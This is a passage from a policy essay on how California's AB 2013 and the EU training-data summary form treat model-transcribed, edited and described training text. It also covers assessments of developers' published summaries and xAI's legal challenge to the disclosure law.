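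A literal reader could disagree, because a language model trained on RolmOCR's transcripts is trained directly on another model's outputs, and turning an image into text isn't obviously cleaning or enrichment. This argument is strongest for the paragraphs that RolmOCR generated for blank pages, because those paragraphs have no human source to report. But Hugging Face didn't set out to create them as training data, and the section seems to be about data that someone made on purpose.

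Under the public dataset heading, a developer must name and link any dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of its public data of that type. These links sometimes let readers find out how the data was processed. A reader who sees FinePDFs listed, for example, can open its dataset card and learn about the use of RolmOCR. If the developer had run RolmOCR on its own PDFs instead, the reader would have no dataset card to consult.

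The term "processing" in California's law should cover transcription. Tene, in *California's AB 2013*, reads "data" and "datasets" broadly enough to include any item used in training, raw or structured. But the disclosure requirement applies only to modifications by the developer, so a company that downloads FinePDFs could leave out Hugging Face's changes. A transcript is probably not synthetic data, because it is supposed to reproduce the page's text rather than create new text that resembles it.

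The EU exclusion fits editing best, since most developers use the word "clean" for this step, but the form doesn't define cleaning. Deleting page numbers clearly qualifies, while adding a multiple-choice quiz, as in MegaMath-Pro's version of the matrix blog post, clearly goes beyond cleaning. Phi-4's rewritten sentences fall somewhere between, and Alibaba hasn't disclosed enough about Qwen3's refinement step to place it.

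Under AB 2013, the developer must report the editing as cleaning. The edited version could also count as synthetic data if the transcript is the "seed" and the two share statistical characteristics. On a literal reading, correcting a typo would make a document synthetic, which legislators almost certainly didn't intend. When the bill passed, its author, Jacqui Irwin, described the disclosure as covering synthetic data used "to fill gaps in data sources", according to TCAI's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*. Her description seems to fit newly composed text better than edited text.

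The EU form comes close to settling how to treat a chart description, because it names text descriptions of images as enrichment. Some doubt remains because the form presents them as metadata, whereas a description pasted between two paragraphs becomes part of the text. Even so, a developer could rely on the exclusion with some confidence. The result is odd because the description has a clearer exemption than the transcript, even though a model chose every word of the description and perhaps one word of the transcript.

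Adding a description to a chart is a modification under AB 2013. The description probably isn't synthetic data, since a sentence shares few statistical characteristics with a bar chart. Irwin's phrase, however, supports counting it as synthetic data, because a description fills the kind of gap that a chart without text leaves.

### What developers have published

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, assessed five early disclosures against 242 criteria drawn mostly from the form. "Transparency" measures how clear and complete the information is, and "usefulness" measures how easily someone could act on it. The middle columns give the scores for synthetic and other data.

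| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Overall grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 100% | Not applicable | A, A+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 100% | 100% | B+, C+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 100% | Not applicable | B+, A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 60% | 0% | B+, B+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 9% | 0% | D, F |

Hugging Face lost points because it left out the field for generating models that are on the market and put that information in the field for models that aren't. Apertus has no usefulness score here, which suggests that its developers answered "no" to the question about synthetic data. Even with that answer, models could have written some of the training text, because synthetic datasets that are already public belong under the public dataset heading.

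Microsoft's document for Phi-4 follows the structure of the EU template but omits whole sections. Microsoft doesn't present it as the EU summary, which isn't due until 2027 for a model this old. Microsoft didn't answer the question about whether it had used public data, and wrote instead that it follows the laws on personal information.

The gaps in that document affect other companies' disclosures. If a model's training data came from another model on the market, the EU form requires a link to that other model's summary, if available. NVIDIA has listed Nemotron-CC-Math as synthetic data generated by Phi-4, though the exclusion for cleaning seems not to require this. A reader who followed the link to learn what shaped Phi-4's edits would reach the lowest-graded of the five documents.

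The largest developers were slower to publish. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reproduces the short passages that OpenAI, Google and Mistral offered in late 2025. Google's passage on Gemini 3 Pro lists "AI-generated synthetic data" among the sources. That phrase could mean invented math problems, rephrased web pages or both, and a reader can't tell whether Google would also apply it to a transcribed PDF.

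AI companies published fuller summaries as enforcement approached. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the earlier assessment, gave most of them a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. The lab found some of the wording unclear. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. The wording about synthetic data was similarly unclear, even though the form has fields for it.

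Most developers who named Common Crawl as a source also left out which of its dated releases they had used. Without that, nobody can look up the PDFs in the release and check the transcripts against the original pages.

By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a C and a D+. Pleias, the maker of OCRonos, had the best grades, with two A+ marks for its Baguettotron and Monad models. The tracker listed no summary from Alibaba.

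Readers can learn little about ingestion from these grades. The criteria follow the form, which has no required field for transcription or text cleaning, so a developer could earn a high grade without mentioning either.

### Trade secrets and burden

Elon Musk's xAI has made the fullest case against disclosure. It sued California in December 2025, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It says AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague.

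In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit against it continues. PPC Land reports that he let the suit proceed, partly because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against xAI, but found the trade-secret claim too abstract. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An injunction requires showing that a win is likely, however, and *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (Brittain, 2026) reports that he found xAI had not done so.

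xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California defended the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The company presented its appeal on November 18, 2026, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

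Open Future (2024), a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, accepts that trade secrets deserve protection but argues that they should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information the public has good reason to see. Major copyright holders said that a draft of the EU's separate, voluntary code of practice "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" (Fortune, 2025).

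The trade-secret argument has some merit for ingestion, because a good cleaning prompt takes work to develop and a competitor could copy it in minutes. But a developer can disclose that a VLM transcribed its PDFs without publishing the prompt. Alibaba voluntarily disclosed this for Qwen3, and NVIDIA and Ai2 also published their prompts.

The other common defense is that the requirements are burdensome or unclear. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI said in January 2026, six months after the form was published, that they were still working to understand the requirements. Researchers replied in Tech Policy Press that much smaller developers had already filed. One of these is SpeakLeash, an open collaboration of Polish volunteers and researchers.

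Longer summaries would not necessarily be better. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue that disclosure rules often miss their aims because lawmakers pay too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A required field reading "Did you use AI models to process your data?" would reveal little, since nearly every large developer would answer yes. Readers could tell a corpus like FinePDFs from one that a model had freely rewritten if developers reported which models wrote or edited the training text, for roughly what share of the tokens, and with what measured error rate. Developers can already give those answers in the optional processing box in Section 3, and the Commission has said it will review the form in light of experience.
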